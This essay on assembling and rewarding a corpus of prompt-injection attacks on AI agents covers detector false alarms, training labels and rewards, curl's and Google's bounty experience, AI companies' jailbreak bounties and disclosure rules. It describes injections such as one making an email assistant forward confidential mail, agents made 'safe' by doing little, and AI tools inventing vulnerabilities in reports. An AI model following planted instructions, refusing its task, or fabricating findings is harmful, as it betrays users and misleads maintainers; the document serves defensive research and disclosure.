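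These prompts are deliberately difficult, so the figures do not describe normal traffic, but they matter for people who work on security. One of the study's simpler detectors assigned an 85% probability of being an attack to a request for help making a legal research tool resist hijacking.

Even a low rate of false alarms is a problem when attacks are rare. The best detector wrongly flagged only 1.2% of ordinary harmless text, but if one input in 1,000 were an attack, about 93% of its alarms would be false.

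Making the detector less sensitive did not solve the problem. Shire and Kim tried every threshold on the three detectors they had trained, and none kept the F1 score at 0.95 or higher while blocking at most 10% of the harmless prompts from public collections. The best detector gave about a third of all the harmless test prompts at least a 90% probability of being attacks.

The researchers then added 419 harmless prompts that resembled attacks to the training data. Over-blocking fell from 48.1% to 0.1% on prompts they had written, but only from 31.4% to 31.0% on prompts from public collections. With a second detector, it fell from 48.4% to 1.2% on the researchers' prompts and from 46.1% to 39.0% on the public ones.

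The detectors overfitted to the harmless examples. The new training prompts had the same style as the researchers' own test prompts, and the detectors learned to accept that style. Training on 419 harmless examples instead of 100 gave about the same result on the public prompts. The obvious next experiment, which Shire and Kim did not run, is to test whether harmless examples from public collections work better.

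### What to record for training

A corpus that developers will use for training should label each attack's technique. Without labels, nobody can tell whether a thousand new entries add ten techniques or one. Ecologists have a similar problem when they measure the diversity of species, and one of their formulas would work here. If *p*ᵢ is the share of attacks that use technique *i*, the effective number of techniques is

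1 / Σ *p*ᵢ².

A collection of 1,000 attacks spread evenly over ten techniques scores 10. If 910 of the attacks use one technique and the other nine techniques have ten attacks each, the collection scores only about 1.2. In that case, a developer could train on a balanced sample instead of the whole collection.

The labels will be imperfect. When two people independently sorted 150 of Shire and Kim's attacks into six types, they agreed on about 81%. Many attacks also combine techniques, so the corpus should allow several labels per entry, and the formula should divide the entry's share among them. Contributors should not have the final say on labels if the corpus pays more for new techniques.

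Each attack should also come with two harmless counterparts. The first is the same environment without the attack text, which Chen and colleagues' method needs to calculate what the agent should have done. The second is text that looks like an attack and sits in the same place. In the inbox example, this could be a newsletter about email scams that quotes a malicious instruction. The assistant should summarise the newsletter like any other message. Shire and Kim's results suggest that this material should come from many real sources, because examples by a single author may teach the model only that author's style.

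Knowing the position of the attack text lets a developer check that the attacks are not all at the end of a document. It also makes it possible to use some training methods that depend on exactly which words the attacker wrote. PIPETTE, for example, compares how likely each word of the agent's response would be if the agent were told to ignore the planted text with how likely it would be if the agent were told to obey it. Words that are more likely in the first case earn a higher reward.

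Finally, every entry needs a task that the agent must still complete, and a way to check that it did. Otherwise, training can produce an agent that is safe because it does very little. When He and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B by imitation on RL-Hammer's attacks, the best attack succeeded on only six of the 40 hard tasks. But with no attack present, the agent completed 15 of 97 ordinary tasks, down from 39. With the full PIPETTE training, it completed 40.

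The simplest reward that takes both goals into account is

*r* = *u*(1 − *a*),

where *u* is 1 if the agent completes the user's task and *a* is 1 if the attacker succeeds. An agent that stops work at the first suspicious email scores 0, but so does an agent that sends the attacker money. The two need very different corrections, so a corpus should store *u* and *a* separately instead of recording a single pass or fail.

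## curl and Google: what rewards did to vulnerability reports

Each such requirement adds to the work of checking contributions. Software projects that pay strangers to report security flaws have done similar checking for years. The best-documented case is curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet, which runs on billions of devices and has a small group of maintainers.

### The end of curl's bounty

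curl opened a bug bounty in April 2019 and closed it at the end of January 2026. Over that time, reporters earned more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, an average of at least $1,100 each. They sent their reports through HackerOne, a platform that connects outside security researchers with organisations that want to hear about flaws.

In *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025), Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder and lead developer, describes how a team of seven maintainers handled the reports. They usually replied within an hour, then took a few hours to several days to assess each claim. By September 2025 they had received almost 600 reports, and three or four more were arriving each week.

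Before 2025, more than 15% of reports described a real vulnerability. In 2025 that share fell below 5%, while the number of reports more than doubled. To find one real flaw, the team therefore had to assess an average of fewer than seven reports before 2025 and more than 20 in 2025.

Many of the bad reports came from language models. Stenberg's slides for an October 2026 talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, examine one in which the supposedly faulty function did not exist, the debugging session was invented, and the crash never happened. In its notice ending the bounty, quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, the curl project blamed "too strong incentives to find and make up 'problems' in bad faith".

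After payments stopped, curl took reports on GitHub, then returned to HackerOne in March. In April, Stenberg reported in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that reports of invented flaws were no longer a problem. Reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and 15–16% of them described real vulnerabilities. The team was confirming vulnerabilities at least six times as fast as in 2025.

This made the maintainers' work harder, because a good report takes longer to assess than an obvious fake. In June, *curl summer of bliss* (2026) announced that the project would accept no vulnerability reports from 1 July to 3 August, except from customers with support contracts. The maintainers rested and caught up on other work. *What the bliss taught us* (2026) reports that no emergency arose during the break, although Stenberg could not yet tell whether attackers had gained anything from it.

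curl continued to receive vulnerability reports. Its 14 October release fixed 22 vulnerabilities, and the project brought the release forward by a few weeks because one of them was serious (Stenberg, 2026, *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*). Soon afterwards, the team received about ten reports a day for several days, according to Stenberg's newsletter of 24 October.

### Reporting minor flaws in public

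Since 26 October, curl has asked people to use its public issue tracker to report flaws of low or medium severity. Only high and critical ones stay private until a fix is ready. In recent years, more than 90% of submissions have been below high severity, according to *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (Stenberg, 2026).

Stenberg hopes outsiders will help judge the reports and improve the fixes. Researchers with AI tools were already checking each release for mistakes in the latest security fixes, and a public process lets them check the fixes before release. But attackers also see minor flaws earlier. A reporter might post a serious flaw publicly by mistake, but Stenberg considers this unlikely because reporters rarely understate their findings.

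In *Dear Open Source Developers* (2026), Josh Bressers, who writes about open-source security, urged other projects to adopt similar rules because many of them are also overwhelmed. The maintainers of an attack corpus could sort entries in the same way, publishing mild attacks at once and holding back dangerous ones. But sorting attacks on agents is harder because someone can give a mild attack a more harmful goal, as the LLMail-Inject organisers did with their attacks.

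curl had enrolled in OSS Scanner, a service modelled on OSS-Fuzz in which Anthropic scans open-source projects with AI. On 5 November, Anthropic sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities in a single email, and Stenberg posted them publicly over several days to avoid overloading the team. According to *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026), the maintainers confirmed five as vulnerabilities (11.1%), classed 36 as ordinary bugs and found that three were not bugs. The remaining report had the problem backwards, and its suggested patch would have introduced the vulnerability it described.

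Of the 45 reports, 80% were ordinary bugs, compared with about 43% of vulnerability reports earlier in the year. Part of this difference arose because curl had recently become stricter about what counts as a low-severity vulnerability. Still, 41 of the reports identified something worth fixing.

### Did ending the payments raise quality?

curl also paid for reports from 2019 to 2024, when more than 15% were genuine, so payment alone cannot explain the collapse in 2025. A more likely explanation is that language models had made plausible reports so easy to write that even a small chance of a reward justified sending one.

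AI tools also improved in the months after payments stopped. By October, every recent report to curl had involved AI to some extent, yet the reports were typically accurate and often came with working demonstrations, according to Stenberg's *ignore the slop* (2026). Stenberg informally asked other projects whether they had seen the same rise in volume and quality, and people from more than two dozen said yes, including Firefox, Django and the Linux kernel. The end of curl's bounty can't explain a rise across so many projects.

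Removing the money may still have helped. People who had been submitting invented flaws for a chance at a reward no longer had a reason to, and the better tools may have attracted different people. curl's figures cannot separate these effects, because both changes happened within a few months and there was no similar project that kept paying rewards to compare it with.

The Anthropic batch shows that people overstate flaws even when no bounty is offered. curl paid Anthropic nothing for its 45 reports, but the company still labelled as vulnerabilities many flaws that the maintainers considered ordinary bugs. This is probably because its tools are poor at judging what matters for security, which Stenberg considers a general weakness of AI-written reports.

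### Google's pause

Google's experience gives some support to the idea that money matters. On 1 October 2026, the company stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities in its open-source bounty, which covers software such as the programming language Go. *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Google blamed a sharp rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid". Submissions to Bugcrowd, a bounty platform, more than quadrupled during three weeks in March 2026, and most were false positives or low-quality AI findings, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*.

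In the same year, with the same tools available, programmes that paid for reports received mostly bad ones, while curl, which did not pay, received mostly good ones. This suggests that rewards lowered the quality of reports, but the organisations may define a bad report differently. Google's bounty covers flaws that substantially affect users' data. By that standard, the roughly 85% of curl reports that did not describe a vulnerability would also be invalid, even though many led to useful fixes. Google has not published how many of its invalid reports described real bugs.

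In March, Google began to require stronger proof for certain tiers of report, such as reproducing the flaw in OSS-Fuzz or getting a patch accepted by the project (CSO Online, 2026). The rule did not cover every tier, so the later pause does not show that requiring proof fails.

Google still pays outside researchers. It directs them to its other bounties and to a programme that pays for security improvements to its open-source projects, and it has promised an update on the paused reports in early 2027. Google paid a record $17.1 million in bounties in 2025. It expected the total to rise in 2026 even though it had cut some individual rewards, according to Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs*.

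### What bounty hunters look for

Google's own data show that larger rewards can improve what people find. In July 2024, the company raised its top posted reward for flaws in its most sensitive systems from $31,337 to $101,010 and left rewards for the least sensitive tier unchanged. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) compared the 18 months before the change with the six months after.

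The number of vulnerabilities rose by about 37%, but the number that reviewers marked as exceptionally good rose by 211%, from 1.50 to 4.67 a month. The average payment for these high-merit finds rose by 157%, from $5,064 to $13,017. Economists measure this kind of response as an elasticity, the percentage change in quantity divided by the percentage change in price:

211 / 157 ≈ 1.34.

A value above 1 means the finds increased proportionally more than the pay. The estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval 0.36 to 5.39). Google's monthly spending on these finds rose about eightfold, from roughly $7,600 to $60,800, so each additional find cost nearly $17,000.

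Two Google programmes that kept their old rewards had no significant increase, which strengthens the case that higher rewards caused the increase elsewhere. A stricter test for a jump at the moment rewards rose showed one for flaws in the most sensitive systems, but no clear jump in the overall total.

The study also provides little evidence about the kind of worthless reports that overwhelmed curl. Wang and colleagues counted only distinct flaws that reviewers had accepted as vulnerabilities, and they ended the study in 2024 to avoid the effects of AI tools. Higher pay for difficult finds evidently drew skilled people, but it might also have drawn thousands of worthless reports if they had been as easy to generate as they are now.

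Most of the extra high-value finds came from a small number of people. Existing participants focused more on the better-paid flaws, and a few very productive people joined, though the number of newcomers each month hardly changed. Wang and colleagues distinguish professionals, who search for a living, from a larger group who report flaws they come across by chance. Higher rewards mainly affect the professionals. A few people will probably earn most of the money in such a market, much as 50 people supplied most of the successful attacks in Gray Swan's second contest.

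Professionals also choose where to search. In *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016) studied 35 bounty programs on HackerOne and found that the rate of discoveries fell roughly in proportion to *t*^(−0.4), where *t* is the time since launch. The rate drops to about 40% of its earlier level each time a program's age increases tenfold.

Their model explains why people leave a bounty programme. After each find, the chance of making another is multiplied by β, which is below 1, and the reward is multiplied by Λ, so the expected payoff from continuing is multiplied by βΛ. For example, if the chance halves each time and the reward grows by half, the payoff shrinks by a quarter at every step (0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75). In the actual bounties, the chance of another find fell faster than the reward rose, so searchers did better by moving to a new programme.

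Because this model amplifies rewards, they also follow a power law, in which a few people earn far more than the rest. Maillart and colleagues recommend bringing in new people regularly, because each searcher has a different approach and can expect to find only a limited number of flaws in one programme. New tools can have a similar effect. curl's maintainers were confirming more flaws seven years after the bounty opened than at its start, because the latest AI tools found flaws that earlier searchers had missed.

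Competition also produces duplicates. In many bounties only the first person to report a flaw gets paid, and 30–40% of submissions are duplicates, according to *Observations From an Online Security Competition and Its Implications on Crowdsourced Security* (2022). Someone can spend weeks on a flaw and earn nothing. AI has probably made duplicates more common, since people who run the same tool on the same code tend to find the same flaws. curl's maintainers now receive detailed duplicates that people writing independently would be unlikely to produce.

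### Checking costs more than submitting

Stenberg's slides quote an example from the security company Contrast Security. An AI scan of a business application with 1.8 million lines of code cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them at half an hour each would take engineers 1,780 hours and cost $128,000 in labour. Each finding therefore cost about 9 cents to generate and would cost about $36 to check. The company sells security products, and a real team would probably group similar findings, but even a tenth of that checking cost would be about 40 times the cost of generating the findings.

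An attack corpus has the same imbalance, but a program can often check whether an attack worked, as in AgentDojo, whereas a curl maintainer has to decide whether a reported bug matters. Deciding whether an attack adds anything to the corpus takes the most effort.

A working demonstration does not prove that a report is useful. Stenberg complains of reports in which an AI model combines curl's options in ways that no real user would. The bugs are real and reproducible, but fixing them protects nobody. Contributors to an attack corpus could similarly submit attacks that work only because the simulated mailbox is unrealistic, or that exploit a mistake in the success check.

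### Paying per success or per technique

Payment rules determine what a collection contains. Suppose Ana sends 100 working rewordings of a single attack technique, and Ben sends one working example each of three other techniques.

| Payment rule | Ana earns | Ben earns | Total | Cost per technique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 per success | $5,000 | $150 | $5,150 | $1,288 |
| $500 per new technique | $500 | $1,500 | $2,000 | $500 |

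Under the first rule, Ana earns 33 times as much as Ben for a third as many techniques, so Ben would do better to copy her approach next time. The second rule reverses the incentive and costs less than half as much in total. It should also reduce the checking, which costs $36 per submission. Checking all 103 submissions would cost about $3,700. If rewordings earn nothing, Ana has little reason to send more than one submission, and checking four in total would cost $144.

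However, the second rule makes cheating more profitable, because a rewording earns nothing if it is submitted honestly and $500 if it passes as a new technique. If reviewers wrongly accept 5% of Ana's other 99 rewordings, she can expect an extra $2,475 and will again earn more than Ben.

A sliding scale like PIPETTE's novelty bonus does not solve this by itself. If a corpus paid $500 multiplied by that bonus, a rewording that known techniques explained to a degree of 0.9 would earn $50. Ana's 99 rewordings would earn $4,950, almost as much as under the first rule. The organisers would need to set a minimum novelty for payment or update the list of known techniques after each submission.

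Paying nothing for rewordings may also go too far, because developers need some variants to train a defence against a technique. One compromise would be to pay $500 for a new technique and $10 each for up to 20 useful variants. Ana would then earn $700 and Ben $1,500, and Ben could earn more by adding variants.

### Who decides what is new

Anyone who pays for new techniques has a financial reason to classify a submission as already known, and the contributor has one to call it new. The line between new and known techniques is vague enough for both to argue in good faith. For example, one attack might claim that the user's task is finished, and another that the user has changed the task. These could count as two techniques, or as one because both mislead the agent about what the user wants.

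curl's public process is a useful model for handling such disputes. A maintainer marks each new report as awaiting assessment, and anyone may comment before the team decides on its severity. If someone later makes a convincing objection, the team can reconsider, as Stenberg (2026) explains in *Scrutinize our assessments*. There is also an outside check. If curl refuses to list a genuine vulnerability in the CVE programme, the international catalogue of known flaws, the reporter can appeal and another body can list it.

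The public cannot compare attacks that a corpus keeps secret. Its maintainers could instead publish a short description of each technique and let a panel from several organisations, none of which pays the rewards, settle disputes about the attack texts. Contributors could also check the descriptions to see what the corpus already contains. Without them, they might spend weeks on a technique that somebody else has already submitted.

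The panel should hear disputes without knowing who wrote each attack, and its decisions should set precedents. A language model could do the first comparison, but contributors would soon learn which changes of wording make it label an old technique as new. Regular human checks of accepted entries would show how often this happens.

### Credit, deposits, limits and automatic reproduction

Projects can offer credit instead of money. curl offers no rewards but names reporters in its security notices, and it receives more reports than it did when it paid. This may not work for every collection, because curl is famous and many people want credit for finding a flaw in it. *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty Ecosystem* (2023) surveyed people who take part in bounties and found that rewards and the chance to learn were the most important benefits, while reputation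 was among the least important. The respondents had chosen to look for bugs for money, so the results are weaker evidence about people who would contribute for free.

Credit can also distort what people submit. *A Deep Dive Into How Open-Source Project Maintainers Review and Resolve Bug Bounty Reports* (Ayala, Ngo and Garcia, 2025) surveyed maintainers who had reviewed bounty reports. Their hardest problems included pressure to review and hunters who cared mainly about money or getting credit for a CVE entry. A corpus that ranks contributors by number of entries would encourage the same behaviour, so it should credit techniques instead.

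A refundable deposit makes careless submissions expensive. Let *R* be the reward, *s* the cost of preparing a submission, *d* the deposit that a contributor loses if the submission fails, and *q* the chance that it succeeds. Submitting pays on average when

*qR* − (1 − *q*)*d* > *s*, or *q* > (*s* + *d*) / (*R* + *d*).

With a $500 reward, a 9-cent cost and no deposit, it pays to submit anything with a better than one in 5,500 chance of success. A $20 deposit raises the threshold to about 3.9%, and a $50 deposit raises it to 9.1%. But a deposit also discourages students, people in poorer countries and anyone with an unusual idea that reviewers might reject. The organisers could waive it for people whose earlier entries held up, or keep it only when results are fabricated.

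Limits on submissions cost contributors no money. In October, curl began to allow each contributor only two open pull requests (proposed code changes) at a time because it was getting too many poor AI-assisted ones. A corpus could likewise let each person have two attacks awaiting review. Ana would then have to choose the best two of her 100. People can get around this limit by opening several accounts, especially if money is at stake, so it works best when organisers verify contributors' identities.

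Automatic reproduction removes much of the burden of reviewing attacks. Before a person looks at an attack, the system could run it repeatedly in a standard environment and reject it if it never reaches the attacker's goal. If an attack works one time in ten, 29 runs give a 95% chance of at least one success. Contributors could state the success rate they expect, so that the system runs less reliable attacks more times before rejecting them. They could also pay for extra runs of a very unreliable attack and get the money back if it works.

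A corpus could also follow Google's requirement of an accepted patch by asking contributors for something useful in itself. For an agent attack, this could be the harmless lookalike text and the task check that developers need for training. Preparing these takes effort, which discourages mass submission. Reviewers would have to check them too, so it makes sense to ask for them only after the attack has worked.

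## AI companies' bounties and the rules for disclosing AI flaws

Someone who finds an attack on a commercial agent can report it to the agent's developer instead of giving it to an open corpus. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all pay for some of these reports. Their rules limit what a finder may later give to a corpus, because someone who shares a flaw too early can lose the reward or the company's promise not to sue.

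### What the bounties cover

OpenAI's first bounty, opened in 2023, excluded problems with how its models behave because they "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", according to TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*. All three companies still exclude ordinary jailbreaks from their public bounties, but OpenAI and Google now pay for some prompt injections against agents.

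The table compares the rules that matter most for agents. Anthropic's rules are from May 2026. Google's come from its AI bounty, which opened in October 2025, and a copy of its general bounty rules from February 2025.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | Separate email address; occasional tests for selected researchers | Private campaigns only | Feedback button in the product |
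| Indirect prompt injections | Not mentioned by name | Accepted if they work at least half the time | Accepted if they cause a listed harm |
| Proof | Working demonstration | Reproducible hijacking that causes harm or leaks data | Realistic attack scenario |
| Highest reward | $25,000 in a restricted jailbreak test | $7,500 in the safety bounty at its launch; $50,000 for a jailbreak in biology | $20,000 before any bonus |
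| Who can be paid | Anyone not under US sanctions | Researchers who apply | Anyone not under sanctions or in Russia |
| Publication | After Anthropic confirms in writing | Confidentiality agreement in the biology programme | After reasonable advance notice |

In practice, Google pays for prompt injections that do damage, but not for those that only make the model write something odd. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that prompt injections are out of scope, but attacks that change a victim's data or leak sensitive information are in scope. OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* gives two examples that qualify, and both are injections. One makes Google Home unlock a door, and the other sends the attacker a summary of the victim's email.

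Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025), in *How we're securing the AI frontier*, explain that Google sends other complaints about model behaviour to the feedback button because the button records the context and model version, which Google's safety teams need when they retrain the model. This is a sensible way to collect data, but it gives skilled people little reason to spend a week looking for an attack.

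Anthropic excludes "issues related to model content and responses", including jailbreaks, from its public bounty. It accepts reports of ways to make Claude Code, its coding agent, run a command without the user's permission. A prompt injection that does this probably falls under the bounty. It is less clear where to report one that makes Claude leave an email out of a summary.

Anthropic also pays only once for several flaws with the same underlying cause, which removes the reward for rewording an attack. But it has to decide what counts as the same cause. In May it was working on a broad fix for the permission problem in Claude Code and warned that it would probably close new reports as duplicates if the fix would cover them. Finders can't check whether the fix covers their reports until it is released.

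### What the bounties pay

By October 2025, Google had paid more than $430,000 for AI-related flaws, compared with $17.1 million across all its bounties in 2025. OpenAI's security bounty, which covers conventional software flaws, had rewarded 409 issues by March 2026, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Launches Safety Bug Bounty to Catch AI Abuse*.

OpenAI raised its security rewards in November. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* that the midpoints of the reward ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average. A critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT can now earn up to $30,000, and an exceptional one up to $100,000. Bonuses for good reports and for repeat contributors can bring the total to $172,000. OpenAI also applied the new ranges to reports awaiting payment and topped up rewards from the previous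 30 days.

Attacks on agents usually fall under OpenAI's separate safety bounty, which opened in March 2026. Its top reward at launch was $7,500, according to Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. The highest security reward is about 23 times as large, and OpenAI may move a report from one bounty to the other. People who find an injection therefore have a strong incentive to present it as a conventional security flaw.

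Under its general rules, Google multiplies a reward by 1.5 if the report includes a root-cause analysis and a proposed fix. This probably explains the $30,000 in OODA Loop's headline. The bonus suits ordinary software better than agents. Someone who finds a prompt injection can often suggest a permission rule that would stop it, but can rarely explain why the model followed the injected text.

### Anthropic's public jailbreak test

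The best-documented outcome comes from a week in February 2025, when Anthropic invited the public to attack its constitutional classifiers, which are filters that check a model's inputs and outputs for dangerous material, such as help with chemical weapons. Participants tried to get a demonstration version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a chatbot without tools, to answer eight levels of forbidden questions.

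Anthropic counted 339 participants and more than 300,000 chats. Four participants passed all eight levels and shared $55,000. One used a universal jailbreak, a single technique that consistently gets past the safeguards, and another used a nearly universal one. The other two combined several jailbreaks.

Only one of the 339 participants found a universal jailbreak, but if the winner had posted the technique online, the other 338 could have used it the same day. The test was also cheap for Anthropic, which paid about 18 cents per chat, not counting its staff's time or the unpaid work of everyone who lost.

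Anthropic later tested an updated system before its release, offering up to $25,000 for a verified universal jailbreak, compared with $15,000 in an earlier programme. It began the test with researchers who had taken part in that programme. The company wanted to find weaknesses in the stronger protections it expected future models to need.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* offered $25,000 to the first person whose single prompt got the model to answer five biosafety questions in a new chat without triggering moderation. In July, OpenAI made the programme permanent and private and doubled the reward. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and those OpenAI accepts sign a confidentiality agreement.

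### What secrecy costs

The companies don't publish how many bounty findings they later release, so outsiders can't calculate what share reaches a public corpus. For OpenAI's biology programme, that share is presumably close to zero. The large public collections described earlier came mostly from contests, games and published papers. But even contests can release very little. Gray Swan published 95 of the 8,648 successful attacks from its second contest, about 1%.

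Keeping a working biology jailbreak secret is reasonable, since publishing it could help someone make a weapon. But a confidentiality agreement may also stop the finder from describing the general technique or warning another company. That company's researchers might then spend weeks rediscovering the same weakness, or miss it. University groups that build defences also get no examples to train or test on.

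Secrecy also makes it hard to check how a company handles reports. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper describes from personal experience the inconsistent reporting channels and complicated confidentiality agreements that finders face. The companies assess the reports internally and have an incentive to play down their severity. This account gives only one side, and companies may have good reasons to reject a particular report, but outsiders cannot tell whether a rejection was justified if a confidentiality agreement covers the evidence.

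Companies could reduce these drawbacks without releasing any attack texts. For each accepted report, they could publish the class of technique, the model, the success rate and how long they took to respond. Corpus maintainers could use these records to find which techniques their corpus lacks. The agreements could also expire when the company retires the affected model.

Some testing will probably become even less visible. On 2 November, OpenAI announced that researchers from the security company Cathedral would work with its staff to attack its defences using OpenAI's models. Such work may find more flaws than a public bounty, but contractors have less freedom than independent researchers to publish what they find.

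### Why AI flaws strain coordinated disclosure

Coordinated disclosure works well when one company makes the software and a patch removes the flaw. A deadline, such as OSS-Fuzz's 90 days, stops the company from delaying the patch indefinitely. Flaws in AI agents often violate one or more of these assumptions.

The same attack may work on one attempt and fail on the next, so deciding whether a flaw exists requires a minimum success rate. OpenAI's bounty program sets this at 50%. A prompt injection that works 10% of the time doesn't qualify, even though a thief could send it to thousands of inboxes. If retraining lowered an attack's success rate from 60% to 40%, the attack would no longer qualify, but it would still be dangerous.

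Measuring an attack's success rate takes many runs. Suppose a company tries each reported attack ten times and accepts it if at least half the attempts succeed. If the runs are independent, the company would accept an attack with a true success rate of 40% 37% of the time, and reject one with a true rate of 60% 17% of the time. With 100 runs, it would accept the 40% attack only about 3% of the time. A company that tries an attack only a few times may therefore reject a valid report by chance.

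The same weakness can also affect several companies at once. In *ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026), an attacking model held conversations of up to ten rounds with three leading models of early 2026. When the attacking model framed a request for a fake academic abstract as research, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro complied in the first round, while GPT-5.2 did not comply. Each model had only one conversation per request, so the result is weak evidence of how often this framing works. Owiredu-Ashley withheld the attack prompts, which makes the attacks harder to copy but does not by itself help Anthropic or Google fix the weakness.

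Companies notified of the same weakness will not all respond at the same speed. If one fixes it in two weeks and describes it publicly, attackers can try the idea on the others.

Retraining a model may only partly fix a weakness, and the weakness may return in a later model. A finder who sees an attack fail in March can't assume that it will fail on the model released in June. Disclosure therefore requires repeated testing, which most bounties don't pay for.

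Open-weight models are the hardest case because once a developer releases a model's weights, anyone may be running a copy or a modified version. The developer can publish a more resistant model, but it cannot recall the old one or find everyone who uses it. The makers of products built on the model are best placed to protect those users, since they can add filters and permission rules around it.

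### Proposals for a shared system

In 2025, more than 30 researchers led by Shayne Longpre of MIT proposed a common system for reporting AI flaws in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. Longpre described the existing situation as "a little bit of the Wild West", according to MIT Media Lab's *Researchers Propose a Better Way to Report Dangerous AI Flaws*. Stanford HAI reported that people who found flaws either emailed the developer privately and heard nothing more, or shamed the company on social media, and that neither ensured a fix.

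The researchers want finders to use a standard flaw report. A report of an injection would need much the same information as a corpus entry. Developers could compare standard reports more easily, and finders would not have to rewrite the same information for every company.

They also want companies to give good-faith researchers a safe harbour, which is a promise not to take legal action against people who follow agreed rules. Researchers in ordinary software security spent years seeking similar protection from the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. AI companies' terms of service are a further obstacle because they may forbid people to seek harmful outputs, which jailbreak testers have to do.

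Under its safe harbour, Anthropic promises not to sue people who look for vulnerabilities in good faith and follow its bounty rules, but those rules exclude jailbreaks. The company invites people to email jailbreaks to a separate address, though it is unclear whether the promise covers people who do so. Barton-Cooper identifies this kind of gap as a general problem. Even a clear promise from one company would not bind others, and OpenAI reminds people who test connections between its agents and outside tools to respect the outside parties' terms.

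The remaining proposal is a Disclosure Coordination Center, which would pass each report to everyone affected. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes how recipients could use tags to subscribe to the reports relevant to them. Meta could subscribe to reports tagged "Llama 3.3", one of its open-weight models, and a government agency to reports about cybersecurity. Bugcrowd suggests the center could also manage the timing of publication.

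Bugcrowd and HackerOne both support the proposals. They would probably gain business from more flaw reporting, so their support is not independent evidence that the system would work. But they have long experience coordinating reports of flaws in ordinary software.

A center would need rules about who may subscribe. Criminals would sign up if anyone could receive reports tagged "Llama 3.3", but if only large developers could, a small company that runs an email assistant on Llama would not hear about the attack. The center could send the full report to developers and tell everyone else the affected model, the type of harm and a temporary defence.

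### What has been adopted

Companies have adopted parts of this. OpenAI and Google now reward injections that do concrete harm, and Anthropic has a safe harbour for its public bounty. HackerOne's records have a field that marks programmes with an AI safe harbour. The field was blank in Anthropic's May 2026 record, which might only mean nobody had filled it in.

Sharing between companies has changed much less. Stanford HAI reported in 2025 that Longpre's team planned to build a prototype website for standard reports and was discussing a trial of the coordination center. In June 2026, *FLARE-AI*, a survey of 12 reporting systems, still found that finders often did not know what to report or where, and that recipients rarely passed reports on, so finders filled in many different forms for the same flaw.

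The survey also found a lack of guidance for strict-liability cases, where the law may punish possession whatever the reason. For example, a tester who shows that a model can produce sexual images of children may commit a crime by saving the images as evidence. A corpus should refuse such entries and explain how to report the flaw without sending the output.

Governments had encouraged outside reporting before Longpre's proposal. The G7's voluntary 2023 code of conduct for advanced AI developers suggests bounties and contests as ways to find weaknesses.

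The CVE catalogue includes at least some attacks on agents. One is EchoLeak, added in 2025, an injection sent in a single email that could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak a user's data. EchoLeak fits the catalogue because it affected one product and Microsoft could fix it. A persuasive text that works 30% of the time on six companies' models is much harder to list. Neither the G7 code nor a CVE entry requires a company to warn its competitors.

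### Following one attack through the rules

Suppose Ana, the contributor from the earlier payment example, builds an email assistant on an open-weight model and tests it on her own computer. She finds a text that makes the assistant forward a confidential message to a stranger, and submits it to an open corpus. The staff keep it private and run it 100 times against each of four agents, with these imaginary results:

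| Agent's developer | Successes in 100 runs | Where to report it | Likely difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 62 | Safety bounty | The true rate could be anywhere from about 52% to 72%, only just above the threshold |
| Google | 20 | AI bounty | Only the first person to report a flaw gets paid |
| Anthropic | 9 | Public bounty or the jailbreak address | The bounty rules do not mention injections |
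| Open-weight developer | 71 | Its security contact, if it has one | Existing copies will stay vulnerable |

Ana found the attack on her own machine. If she had found it on Claude, sending it to the corpus first would have broken Anthropic's disclosure rule, and she might have lost the safe harbour. Anthropic asks people who find a flaw in its systems not to tell any third party that the flaw exists until the company gives written permission. Google usually refuses to pay for flaws that the finder has shared privately for any purpose other than fixing them. Before asking for an attack, a corpus's maintainers should therefore ask contributors where they found it and whether they have signed a confidentiality agreement.

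By testing the attack on commercial agents, the staff have found flaws themselves, so they should follow the same rules and notify all four developers on the same day. Anthropic's rules allow them to report similar flaws to other companies, but it is safest to send each company only its own results, since Google, for example, does not need Claude's success rate to fix Gemini. The staff should also tell the makers of widely used email assistants built on the open-weight model, and suggest a temporary defence such as asking the user before forwarding anything.

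Ana and the corpus's staff need to agree in advance on who collects any reward. Anthropic requires whoever submits a report to be the rightful author of the work. The simplest arrangement may be for Ana to submit the reports herself, using the staff's test results. The bounties could pay her far more than the $500 in the earlier example, so she will probably want to submit them quickly.

The corpus will find it harder to decide how long to wait before publishing an attack. Google asks for reasonable notice, and Anthropic sets no limit on how long its confirmation may take. If the corpus promised to wait for every company's approval, one slow reply could keep an attack secret indefinitely. It could adopt a 90-day deadline, as OSS-Fuzz does, but publishing without Anthropic's approval might put the corpus's staff outside the company's safe harbour. The corpus should try to negotiate a deadline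 with the main developers before it accepts any attacks.

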